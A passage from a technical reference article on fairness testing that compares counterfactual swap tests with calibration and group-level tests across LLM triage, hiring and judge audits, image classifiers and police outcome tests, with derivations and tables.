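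If the outcome causes the features, a counterfactually invariant model must have error-rate balance. If the features cause the outcome and a common cause links the outcome to the attribute that shouldn't matter, an invariant model must have demographic parity. If selection creates that link instead, and the link is purely spurious, an invariant model must again have error-rate balance. Invariance does not imply calibration within groups in any of these cases.

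The symptoms in a triage record can be a cause or an effect of the outcome, depending on which outcome the model predicts. Symptoms lead doctors to admit a patient, whereas a heart attack causes symptoms. An auditor who switched the outcome from admission to a confirmed heart attack might therefore need to look for a different pattern in the data.

Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when a developer penalizes the wrong kind of group difference during training. They penalized differences either in scores overall or in scores among items with the same outcome. In one experiment, they attached artificial markers to the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, where the outcome caused the text. Editing the markers changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty, but at least 2.8% with the mismatched one. In a second experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives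 in ordinary reviews, and the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps where the outcome caused the text.

Even the right trace is necessary but not sufficient, because it describes whole groups and changes to individual scores can cancel.

### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Calibrated scores average to the base rate within each group, so they can't have the same distribution in groups with different base rates. If counterfactual fairness were always equivalent to demographic parity, it would therefore conflict with calibration wherever base rates differ.

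Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are essentially equivalent. To show that the first implies the second, they assume that the background factors used by a counterfactually fair model are independent of the group. Predictions based only on those factors then have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for its model of graduate admissions, provided there is no hidden common cause.

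The implication depends on that independence. In the hospital with absent men, selection links sex to symptoms, and a counterfactually fair model rates 67% of men and 50% of women as urgent.

To show that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter take any model that has demographic parity and define its output to be the background factor. In a causal model built around that factor, changing the group leaves the prediction unchanged. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that such a mathematical construct need not describe what would have happened to a real person.

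Silva's counterexample concerns a feature X, such as a test result, that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each group. The model outputs

(X − μ_A) / σ_A,

which measures how far a person stands above or below their own group's average. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so the model has demographic parity. But consider a woman with an output of 2. What she would have received as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between people's results in the actual world and in the world where they belonged to the other group. If ρ is 1, she would still have received 2. If ρ is 0.5, her expected output as a man is 1, and if ρ is 0, it is 0. Since nobody can observe the same person in both worlds, no dataset can reveal ρ.

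Rosenblatt and Witter had partly anticipated the objection. They acknowledged that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified, as Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) had shown in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. Their own claim applies when the analyst is free to choose any causal model. The theorem holds on that reading, but Silva is right that it is not an equivalence in any useful sense, because it mainly shows how easily an analyst can certify a model as counterfactually fair by choosing convenient causal assumptions.

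### Choosing which causal paths to allow

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) treats demographic parity and calibration as two ends of a range. It separates three kinds of link between a group and a score: a direct effect, an indirect effect through features that the group influences, and a spurious link through features, such as age, that are related to the group but not caused by it. Someone must decide whether using each link is legitimate. The paper uses "business necessity", a term from discrimination law, for the legitimate links.

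A legitimate link should contribute exactly as much to the score as it does to the real outcome, and any other link should contribute nothing. Treating every link as legitimate leads to calibration, while treating none as legitimate leads to demographic parity.

A swap test concerns only the direct effect of sex, which in case 1 raises men's chance of admission by 0.1. Changing "woman" to "man" should raise the score by 0.1 if the hospital considers that effect legitimate, and leave it unchanged otherwise. When sex has no direct effect on the outcome, as in case 4, the score should stay the same either way, so there is no conflict.

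The analysis also shows how a model can be calibrated despite a direct effect. In case 1, women with moderate symptoms shared a score with men who had mild ones. Being male added 0.1 to those men's risk, but their milder symptoms lowered it by 0.1. A calibrated model has to group people so that such differences offset each other.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to the COMPAS data and found no detectable direct effect of race on reoffending (−0.1 percentage points, plus or minus 2.6). But changing a white defendant's race while holding the other recorded features fixed raised COMPAS's predictions by an estimated 6 points, plus or minus 3. This estimate assumes that the data contain every relevant feature. If COMPAS used information that differed by race and was missing from the dataset, that information's influence would count as a direct effect of race.

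They also trained models on the same data with different sets of allowed links. Allowing none gave the smallest difference in scores between groups and the worst calibration, while allowing both indirect and spurious links gave the largest difference and the best calibration. The trade-off therefore remains under this framework, but modellers address it by judging which particular causes may affect the scores rather than by choosing between two statistics.

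### What do causal criteria cost?

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal fairness criteria can harm the people they are meant to protect. They simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which affected their academic preparation and test scores. For each criterion they tested, some other admissions policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this is true of most of the criteria, including counterfactual fairness, for almost every possible population.

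In their example, counterfactual fairness allows only a lottery. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the test scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group.
3. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. If any test score was possible, everyone in the other group must have the same maximum chance.
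4. Each remaining applicant's chance must also equal an average over members of that other group, so it too is the maximum.

The lottery result depends on uncertainty about the counterfactual score. If race shifted everyone's test score by the same known amount, the college could use cut-offs that differed by that amount and still be counterfactually fair. The result also does not apply to a swap test, which keeps the test score fixed, so a college that ranks applicants by test score alone passes.

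Anthis and Veitch prove that if selection caused the link between group and outcome, the best counterfactually fair model can be the most accurate model in a population free of selection bias. If the selection depended on the outcome, the overall outcome rate must also be the same in the biased and unbiased populations. In their experiment with a mismeasured outcome, which the proof does not cover, the fair model was less accurate than an unconstrained model on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%).

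In one paper's admissions example, race affects preparation and, through it, graduation. The other paper assumes a purely spurious link, which excludes such effects. Whether counterfactual fairness has drawbacks therefore depends partly on whether the difference in outcomes is an artefact of the data or a real consequence of group membership.

### Making groups look alike inside a model

Some developers pursue another kind of invariance. A machine-learning model often converts its input into an internal set of numbers, called a representation, and calculates the score from it. Developers can train the model so that the representation has the same distribution in every group, which is meant to stop the model from using group membership.

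Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, prove that a model cannot be calibrated within groups if its representations have the same distribution in every group but base rates differ. The scores calculated from those representations also have the same distribution in every group, so the model has demographic parity, which is incompatible with calibration in this case. The researchers also considered matching the representations only among people with the same outcome, which produces error-rate balance and also generally conflicts with calibration.

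They tested both methods on five tabular datasets. The table shows the results for Adult, a census dataset used to predict high incomes, after they removed half the high earners from the group that had fewer. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random person who is not one. The intercept gap is the difference, in log-odds, between the corrections the two groups' scores need.

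| Training on Adult | AUROC | Calibration intercept gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Same distribution in both groups | 0.79 | 2.12 |
| Same distribution at each outcome | 0.86 | 1.80 |

A gap of 2.12 corresponds to roughly an eightfold difference in odds. Requiring the same distribution widened the intercept gap on all five datasets, though the increase was much smaller on some, such as the Dutch census data, where the gap grew from 2.00 to 2.32. The representations became only approximately invariant. On Adult, a separate classifier could still predict group membership slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58, down from 0.93.

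This proof concerns distributions across whole groups, whereas a swap test compares the two members of a counterfactual pair, so it does not show that a model that passes a swap test must be miscalibrated. In the hospital with absent men, the model is calibrated and gives the same rating to any two patients who differ only in sex. Its ratings still have different distributions for women and men because the men who come to the hospital are sicker. As Parikh and colleagues point out, forcing the distributions to match can require a model to treat similar patients from different groups differently.

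Matching distributions don't guarantee invariance for pairs either. The earlier model that used a blood test for men and a heart tracing for women had matching distributions but was not invariant for pairs.

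## How large a calibration gap does a directional bias leave?

A directional bias as strong as DeepSeek's should leave an average calibration gap of about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, well within the triage audit's limit of 3 points. This estimate assumes that the audit counted each patient twice, once as a woman and once as a man, with the same outcome both times. The derivation and calculations below are this reference's own analysis, not a published result.

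### An example with 100 patients

Suppose a model rates 100 patients "urgent" or "not urgent", and an auditor runs each patient's description through it once as a man and once as a woman. The model rates 40 patients urgent and 50 not urgent whichever sex is stated. It rates the other 10 urgent when they are described as men and not urgent when they are described as women. The hospital admitted 30 of the 40, 10 of the 50 and 5 of the 10.

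| Rating | Admitted, described as women | Admitted, described as men |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 of 40 (75%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Not urgent | 15 of 60 (25%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The women's admission rate is five points higher in both rows, entirely because of the ten flipped patients. They are less ill than the other urgent patients, so leaving them out raises the women's rate in the first row. They are more ill than the other patients rated not urgent, so adding them raises the women's rate in the second.

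Of the 90 descriptions rated urgent, 65 (72.2%) belong to admitted patients, compared with 25 of the 110 rated not urgent (22.7%). These percentages are the implied risks of the two ratings, so a patient who drops from urgent to not urgent loses 49.5 percentage points of implied risk. Ten women in 100 drop this way, so the average loss is 4.95 points, almost exactly the calibration gap.

### The derivation

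The same reasoning works for any number of levels. Let Y be the outcome, and let A be 1 for a description of a woman and 0 for a description of a man. The covariance of A with another quantity V measures how far V differs between the sexes. If a share q of the descriptions are of women, then

Cov(V, A) = q(1 − q) × (average V for women − average V for men).

1. Replace each level with its implied risk R, the admission rate of all descriptions at that level, women and men together.
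2. Every patient appears once as a woman and once as a man, with the same outcome. The two groups therefore have the same admission rate, and Cov(Y, A) = 0.
3. The law of total covariance splits this zero into a part within levels and a part between levels: 0 = E[Cov(Y, A | R)] + Cov(E[Y | R], E[A | R]).
4. Within level k, the covariance is q_k(1 − q_k) × g_k, where q_k is the share of women at that level and g_k is their admission rate minus the men's. If the level is close to half women, q_k(1 − q_k) is close to 1/4. Averaged over all levels, the first part is therefore about a quarter of the average gap.
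5. The average outcome at each level is R by construction, so the second part equals Cov(R, A). Half of all descriptions are of women, so this is −D/4, where D is the average implied risk of the male versions minus that of the female versions.
6. The two parts add up to zero, so the average gap is approximately D.

Without the approximation in step 4, the result is

Σ P(level k) × 4q_k(1 − q_k) × g_k = D.

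Elzayn and Goldin derive the general form of this equation, for groups that may have different base rates, as an intermediate step in proving their accounting identity. The weights add up to at most 1, so the largest gap at any level is at least D.

Random flips do not bias this estimate, because they are as likely to lower the implied risk of the male version as of the female one. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) showed that if a label shifts the probability of a yes-or-no action by δ, the expected flip rate rises by only δ². The surplus of flips in one direction rises by δ, and the calibration gap rises by δ times the difference in implied risk.

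### The gap to expect for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's flips against women outnumbered those against men by about 410, or 4.4% of pairs. Multiplying this surplus by the difference in admission rate between the levels the patients moved across gives the calibration gap. The table shows the result for each pair of neighbouring levels, using the average of the women's and men's rates. The last column shows what the gap would be if all of DeepSeek's flips, which occurred in 12.0% of pairs, had gone against women.

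| Levels crossed | Difference in admission rate | Average gap from the actual surplus | Average gap if every flip went against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20.5 points | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 and 3 | 14.5 points | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 3 and 4 | 23 points | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 and 5 | 11.5 points | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

The audit reported a largest gap of 1.3 points, about what one would expect when the average is between 0.5 and 1.0. The direction also fits, since after rounding, DeepSeek's admission rate for women was higher than the rate for men at levels 2 and 5 and equal to it at the other three. The bias may therefore be visible in the calibration result, although the audit's formula discards the sign.

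A gap this small can still affect many patients. The surplus is one woman in 23 whom the model rated less urgent because of her label. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a model trained to imitate a Bordeaux hospital's triage decisions. They found that a patient described as a woman was about 2.1% more likely to get a less urgent level than the same patient described as a man, and they estimate that this would mean more than 200,000 such decisions a year across France. If admission rates there differed between urgency levels as much as they do between DeepSeek's levels, the average calibration gap would be only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

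### Could the test have caught a larger bias?

The last column of the table shows that the three-point limit does little to constrain this kind of bias. Even if all of DeepSeek's flips had gone against women, its average gap would have stayed below the limit. For the gap to average three points, the surplus of flips against women would have to reach 13% of pairs if every flip crossed between levels 3 and 4, or 26% if every flip crossed between levels 4 and 5. DeepSeek's total flip rate was lower than both figures.

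The largest gap could still have exceeded three points by chance, or because the flips were concentrated at a level with few patients, where each flip changes the admission rate more. But an auditor shouldn't count on either happening.

The counterfactual pairs are a much more sensitive test. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which counts the flips in each direction and checks whether chance could explain the difference if both directions were equally likely. With 1,122 flips and no bias, that difference would have a standard deviation of about 33. DeepSeek's difference is 410, about twelve times that.

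### Sampling error and the ranking of the models

How much the calibration gap varies by chance depends on which descriptions the audit used. If it used both members of each pair, most of that variation cancels. A patient who gets the same level as a woman and as a man adds the same outcome to both admission rates, so only patients whose level changes with their stated sex can make the rates differ. If DeepSeek had spread its ratings evenly over the five levels, each level would contain about 1,870 descriptions of each sex, including about 224 of each whose counterpart was at another level. The standard error of the gap would then be about half a percentage point.

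The gap varies more by chance at levels with fewer descriptions. If a level had 300 descriptions of each sex, a quarter of them with their counterpart at another level, and an admission rate of 80%, the gap's standard error would be 1.6 points. The audit took the largest of up to five gaps, ignoring the sign, so its figure partly reflects whichever level's gap happened to vary most.

The same calculation for all five models shows that the reported gaps track directional bias poorly. A minus sign means the surplus went against men.

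| Model | Surplus of flips against women | Predicted average gap | Reported largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4% of pairs | 0.5 to 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.7% | 0.0 to 0.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.5% | 0.0 to 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.5% | about −0.1 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −1.8% | −0.6 to −0.1 | 2.0 |

GPT and Mistral have the largest reported gaps but the smallest predicted ones. Their directional bias is far too weak to explain gaps of 2.5 points, so most of each reported gap must have come from chance or from differences that cancel across levels. Ranking the models by reported gap therefore gives almost no information about which of them treats women worse. DeepSeek probably tied for the smallest reported gap by luck.

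### How much depends on the size of the flips

The prediction assumes that each flip moved a patient by one level, which is a reasonable guess for some models but not for others. Aljohani and colleagues measured how often changes exceeded one level when a line about race or language was added to a child's triage record. None did with their own fine-tuned Qwen model, but about 8% did with the original version of that model, 37% with GPT-OSS-120B, and about three quarters with two large medical models, MedGemma-27B-IT and MedGemma-27B-Text-IT.

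The audit does not report how many levels DeepSeek's flips spanned, but at least some must have spanned fewer than two, provided that the audit counted both members of each pair. DeepSeek's admission rates differ by 34.5 to 37.5 points between levels that are two apart. If every flip had spanned two levels, the average calibration gap would have been 1.5 to 1.6 points, which is more than the reported maximum of 1.3.

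The prediction also assumes that flips in both directions crossed the same levels. If the flips against women were all between levels 3 and 4 and those against men were all between levels 4 and 5, the average gap would be 1.4 points. In the opposite arrangement it would be 0.1. The true pattern is unlikely to be as extreme as either case, but the range of 0.5 to 1.0 is an estimate, not a strict bound. Someone with the individual ratings could calculate D exactly.

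### If the audit used only the original patients

Everything so far depends on both records in a pair carrying the same outcome. Guerra-Adames and colleagues state that they combine the original and edited records before splitting them by sex, though they compare triage levels rather than admission rates. The triage audit is unclear about whether it does the same, but its count of 18,714 vignettes includes the edited copies, which suggests that it does.

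The small gaps are further evidence that the copies were included. If the audit had used only the 9,368 originals, half of them women, and DeepSeek had spread them evenly over the levels, the standard error of the gap would be between 1.3 and 2.3 points, depending on the level. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then exceed the three-point limit about half the time, and would stay at 1.3 or below only about 4% of the time. But all five models met the limit, and two had a gap of 1.3. This isn't conclusive, because the models rated the same patients, so their results are not independent.

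With only the originals, women and men can have different admission rates, and Cov(Y, A) need not be zero. The average gap then becomes approximately

(women's admission rate − men's admission rate) − (women's average implied risk − men's average implied risk).

The bias still adds about D to this figure, because it lowers women's implied risk relative to men's, but the gap without the bias could be positive or negative. Suppose the hospital's admission rate was 0.7 points lower for women than for men with the same recorded symptoms. A model that ignored sex would have an average gap of about −0.7, and a bias with a D of 0.7 would bring it to zero. The biased model would resemble case 1, in which the model used sex because sex predicted admission. A small gap would then suggest that the model had matched the hospital's pattern, whether or not that pattern was fair.

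The test would also be too weak to detect the bias reliably. The average gap over all levels would have a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the upper end of the predicted effect. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the bias. An 80% chance would require more than 100,000 patients. The full Boston database is large enough, but a gap found there could still come from the hospital's decisions rather than the model.

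### A flip rate of zero does not limit the calibration gap

A directional bias always leaves some calibration gap when both versions of each patient are counted, but a model can have a calibration gap without any flips. The model in case 2 ignored sex, so its predictions never flipped, but it had a calibration gap of ten points.

A model can pass the swap test and still have a larger gap. If a model puts every patient at level 3, its ratings never change when someone edits the patient's sex, and its calibration gap is the difference between the admission rates for women and men. That gap would be 30 points if the hospital admitted 60% of women and 30% of men, and 100 points if it admitted every woman and no men.

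This also happens with real data. Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS records, with groups defined by race, and on census data, with groups defined by sex. They left the group label out of the inputs, so editing it could not have changed the models' scores, but the models were still miscalibrated between groups. As the researchers added more features, the balance between miscalibration and unequal errors shifted, and sometimes one of them changed sign.

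An audit that counts each patient under both labels would miss this problem. For an invariant model, both versions of a patient have the same level and the same outcome, so the calibration gap is exactly zero, however differently the hospital treats real women and men. More generally, the average gap in such a test equals D, which an auditor can calculate from the pairs and the overall admission rate at each level without knowing any real patient's sex. If the triage audit worked this way, its calibration test was largely a second, less sensitive measurement of the bias the swap test had already found, and it provides no evidence that DeepSeek's levels mean the same thing for real women and men.

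## Where else have the two kinds of test given different answers?

Group-level tests and swap tests have also disagreed about reasoning models, image classifiers and hiring tools, but the group-level test was rarely calibration. Young and Matthews's triage audit may be the only one that reports both a calibration gap and a swap test for the same models. Other studies compare swaps with error rates or with selection rates (the share of each group that gets a particular decision), so the disagreements they find can have different causes from DeepSeek's. Research on human decisions uses a test more like calibration, whose flaws economists have debated for decades.

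### Reasoning models and selection rates

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models treat people more equally when the models reason before answering. They turned up to 5,000 records from each of three datasets into short descriptions and wrote two versions of each, changing only the person's sex or race. Three open-weight models then predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on a credit card payment. Each model made every prediction both with and without reasoning.

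The group-level test compared selection rates, here the share of "yes" answers for each group.

| Model and prediction | Flip rate, no reasoning | Flip rate, reasoning | Selection-rate gap, no reasoning | Selection-rate gap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, income | 3.2% | 9.0% | 2.1 points | 0.4 points |
| QwQ, reoffending | 0.3% | 7.0% | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| QwQ, default | 2.5% | 12.0% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
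| Qwen3, income | 2.1% | 7.9% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, reoffending | 2.9% | 6.9% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3, default | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, income | 2.0% | 13.3% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, reoffending | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, default | 0.2% | 9.7% | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine cases. The selection-rate gap fell in four, rose in four and stayed the same in one. For QwQ's income predictions, the flip rate nearly tripled while the gap almost disappeared.

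The counts of individual flips show how this happened. Without reasoning, QwQ predicted a high income for only the male version in 134 pairs and for only the female version in 27. With reasoning, the counts were 235 and 217, and that difference of 18 pairs out of 5,000 is the 0.4-point gap. Because both groups contain the same records, the selection-rate gap in this study is the surplus of flips in one direction. The flip rate and this directional bias both come from a single swap test, so real differences between women and men cannot affect either.

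For credit card default, QwQ's gap barely changed in size with reasoning, going from 2.1 to 2.6 points, but it reversed direction. The model predicted default more often for the male versions without reasoning and for the female versions with it.

Pan and colleagues emphasise that reasoning created 3,508 flips and resolved only 620. Much of this imbalance arises because the models flipped on only 688 of the 41,404 pairs without reasoning, which left few flips to resolve. Reasoning resolved 90% of those flips and created new ones in about 9% of the pairs whose answers had agreed. The researchers acknowledge that almost any reshuffling of answers would create more flips than it resolved from this starting point.

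They rule out random sampling as the cause because the models always chose the most probable next word. In partial support, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that three of four locally run models never contradicted themselves at that setting. But a long chain of reasoning might also magnify the effect of a harmless rewording, and the study has no paraphrase control. The clearest evidence of bias therefore comes from cases where the answers differed mostly in one direction. When QwQ reasoned about reoffending, it answered "yes" for only the non-white version in 269 pairs and for only the white version in 82.

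### Image classifiers and error rates

In a study of face photographs, the two tests used different images, and training that improved one result worsened the other. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For the swap test, they used an image-editing model to change features such as facial hair, jawline and brow. Human reviewers rejected most of the edits, leaving 230 pairs. The group-level test used the original photographs and measured how much the classifier's error rates differed between women and men with the same true hair colour.

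| Training method | Flip rate | Error-rate gap | Flip rate when hair length changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Penalty for treating the two versions differently | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Same penalty, plus guidance from the ordinary classifier | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

The penalty removed about three quarters of the flips but slightly widened the error-rate gap. On a second set of faces, where the classifier recognised smiles, the penalty also cut the flip rate, from 18.1% to 9.2%, but widened the error-rate gap from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

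Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is related to sex but was meant to stay the same in the edits. A classifier that learns to ignore beards and jawlines can rely more on hair length without failing the swap test. Women and men in the original photographs still differ in hair length, so the classifier's errors still differ by sex. The last column supports this explanation. When the researchers edited only hair length, the penalised classifier changed its answer more often than the ordinary one.

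They also tested the idea on artificial data, using two kinds of image distortion in place of sex and hair length. The penalty kept the flip rate low however closely the two distortions were related, but the error-rate gap grew as they became more closely related. The relationship between the distortions is the kind of open causal path that breaks Anthis and Veitch's link between counterfactual fairness and error-rate balance.

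The third method in the table improved both results, although accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. It trained the new classifier to match the ordinary classifier's average response to the two versions of each face. The ordinary classifier relied less on hair length, so the new one did too. The two goals were therefore compatible in principle, but reducing flips alone did not achieve both.

Methods designed to equalise error rates had mixed effects on the swap test. For smiles, one method cut the error-rate gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points but the flip rate only from 18.1% to 16.1%. For blond hair, all five methods reduced the flip rate, one of them from 10.3% to 4.6%. The blond hair results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that such methods have little effect on flips.

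*FairLLaVA* (2026), a medical imaging study, matches real patients instead of editing images. For example, it pairs a chest X-ray of a woman who has fluid around the lungs with the most similar X-ray of a man who has the same diagnosis. The study's training method reduced the differences by race, age and gender within these pairs. But this is a finer group comparison rather than a swap test, because the two X-rays come from different people and a difference could reflect anything the matching missed.

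### Language-model judges and calibration

Developers often use a language model as a judge to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The judge may favour whichever answer it sees first, so a swap test reverses the order and checks whether the same answer wins. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* defines bias as miscalibration, which means that among comparisons of one kind, such as those with a longer first answer, the judge's confidence in the first answer does not match the share of people who preferred it. The paper distinguishes this from swap consistency and notes that miscalibration does not show whether the order or length caused the judge's choice.

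This is the same kind of group-level test as in the triage audit. The paper reports calibration errors but not flip rates, though the flip rate of one tested method follows from its design. That method runs the judge on both orders of the answers and averages the two confidences, so if the judge answers consistently, the result can't depend on which answer came first.

The averaged judge was still poorly calibrated on PKU, a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons of answers to safety-related questions. Its calibration error for groups defined by length was 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for the paper's own multicalibration method. For groups defined by order, the paper's method had an error of 2.8%, and every other method, including averaging, had an error of at least 7.7%. So a judge can be invariant to order and still be miscalibrated within groups defined by order.

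The result does not show that human preferences differed between those groups at the same level of confidence. The measure is the worst error in any group, so it would also be high if the judge were equally overconfident in all of them. A calibration gap would distinguish the two explanations because it compares the groups directly.

### A hiring audit with real applicants

Social scientists have used swap tests on people for at least fifty years. In a correspondence experiment, or paired audit, they send employers, landlords or other decision makers written applications that differ only in details such as the name. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether employers preferred applicants called Emily and Greg to those called Lakisha and Jamal.

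Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to eight language models from 2023 and 2024. They obtained the résumés and interview videos of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The models rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"), using the résumé and interview transcript.

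The group-level test used GPT-3.5's ratings to compare selection rates among the real applicants, and the result depended on the cut-off. If the district had interviewed only people rated 5, women would have passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have passed more often, and men and women would have passed at nearly equal rates. With a cut-off of 3, the rates would have been nearly equal for all groups. The sample was too small to estimate most of these differences precisely.

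For the swap test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. The models generally gave somewhat higher ratings to versions with women's names and versions with Black, Hispanic or Asian names. For GPT-3.5, this pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

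At a cut-off of 4, the two tests gave opposite results on race. Both could be right, because the real white applicants might have had qualifications that the model rated more highly. The tests also measured different things, since the swap test compared average ratings rather than how many people passed the cut-off. Neither test measured calibration, which would have required data the study didn't have on how well the applicants went on to teach.

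Removing names and pronouns barely changed the selection rates. A model given only these redacted applications would automatically pass a name-swap test, but Gaebler and colleagues found that language models could still infer race and gender from what remained. The researchers therefore regard a name swap as a conservative test that can miss discrimination through other information. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes the same problem with redlining, where lenders use the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

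### Outcome tests for human decisions

Police may search a stopped car if they suspect it contains drugs, weapons or other contraband. An outcome test compares groups of drivers by their hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. If searches of black drivers succeed less often, officers may be searching them on weaker evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test for lending, where the warning sign is a higher success rate. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants.

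An outcome test is essentially half of a calibration test. If "searched" and "not searched" are the two levels of a score, the difference in hit rates between groups is the calibration gap at the first level. The gap at the second level is unknown because nobody knows what was in the cars that officers did not search.

Researchers can rarely run an outcome test and a paired audit on the same human decisions. An invented applicant never starts the job, so there is no performance to measure, and a traffic stop can't be repeated with only the driver's race changed. Studies of human decisions therefore usually compare the outcome test with a benchmark test, a selection-rate test that measures how often each group receives a decision. The benchmark test can mislead if the groups differ in actual risk.

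### A worked example of infra-marginality

Outcome tests can also mislead, even when officers hold everyone to the same standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%.

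Suppose that they stop 1,000 drivers of each race and judge the risk entirely from visible evidence.

| Evidence | Chance of contraband | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 900 | 900 |
| Some | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Strong | 75% | 100 | 0 |

The officers search 100 drivers of each race and find contraband on 75 of the white drivers and 50 of the black drivers, so the hit rates are 75% and 50%. They use the same 10% threshold for everyone, but the outcome test suggests that they set a lower one for black drivers. Their decisions are counterfactually invariant, because changing a driver's race would not change any of them, but there is a calibration gap of 25 percentage points among the drivers they search.

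Now suppose that the officers do have a double standard, and search black drivers on any evidence but white drivers only on strong evidence. In this population they would search the same people and find the same contraband as fair officers, because no white driver falls in the middle row. No calculation based on the original search and hit rates could therefore distinguish the biased officers from the fair ones. A swap would reveal the difference, since all 100 black drivers they searched would have avoided a search had they been white and shown the same evidence.

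The outcome test fails because the bar for searching affects the marginal drivers, those just suspicious enough to search, while a hit rate is an average over everyone above the bar. Economists call this problem infra-marginality because most of those people may be well inside the margin. Simoiu and colleagues credit Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, with the first detailed discussion of it.

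### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues looked for the problem in 4.5 million traffic stops by the state's 100 largest local police departments. They also developed a threshold test, which tries to estimate the bar itself. The test assumes that drivers' risks follow a particular family of curves, and that race and department each shift those curves in a consistent way. It then finds the curves and bars that best fit the observed search and hit rates.

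| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated bar (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14% to 16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3% to 10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5% to 8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11% to 16%) |

All three tests suggest discrimination against Hispanic and black drivers. The hit rates of black and white drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated bar for white drivers is about twice as high. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, the benchmark test does not, and the estimated bar is close to the one for white drivers.

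The benchmark and outcome tests conflicted more often within individual departments. Both indicated discrimination against black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, and they disagreed in the other 42.

Raleigh was one of the departments where the outcome test and the threshold test disagreed. Its officers searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers. The searches succeeded 16% of the time for black drivers and 13% for white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against black drivers, because it estimated a search threshold of 6% for them and 9% for white drivers. The tests probably disagreed because a few searches of black drivers were very likely to succeed. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common per stop for black drivers as for white drivers, and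 such searches succeeded 52% of the time across the whole dataset. They can raise a group's hit rate even if officers also search many of its members on weak evidence.

The threshold test depends on its assumptions about the curves, so it can't settle the matter alone. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented populations that have the same search and hit rates. In both, officers search 71% of the first group and 64% of the second, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both simple tests therefore suggest bias against the first group. They are right in one population, where the bar is 30% for the first group and 35% for the second. In the other population, the bars are 30% and 25%, so the bias is against the second group and both tests are wrong.

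### Combining search rates with hit rates

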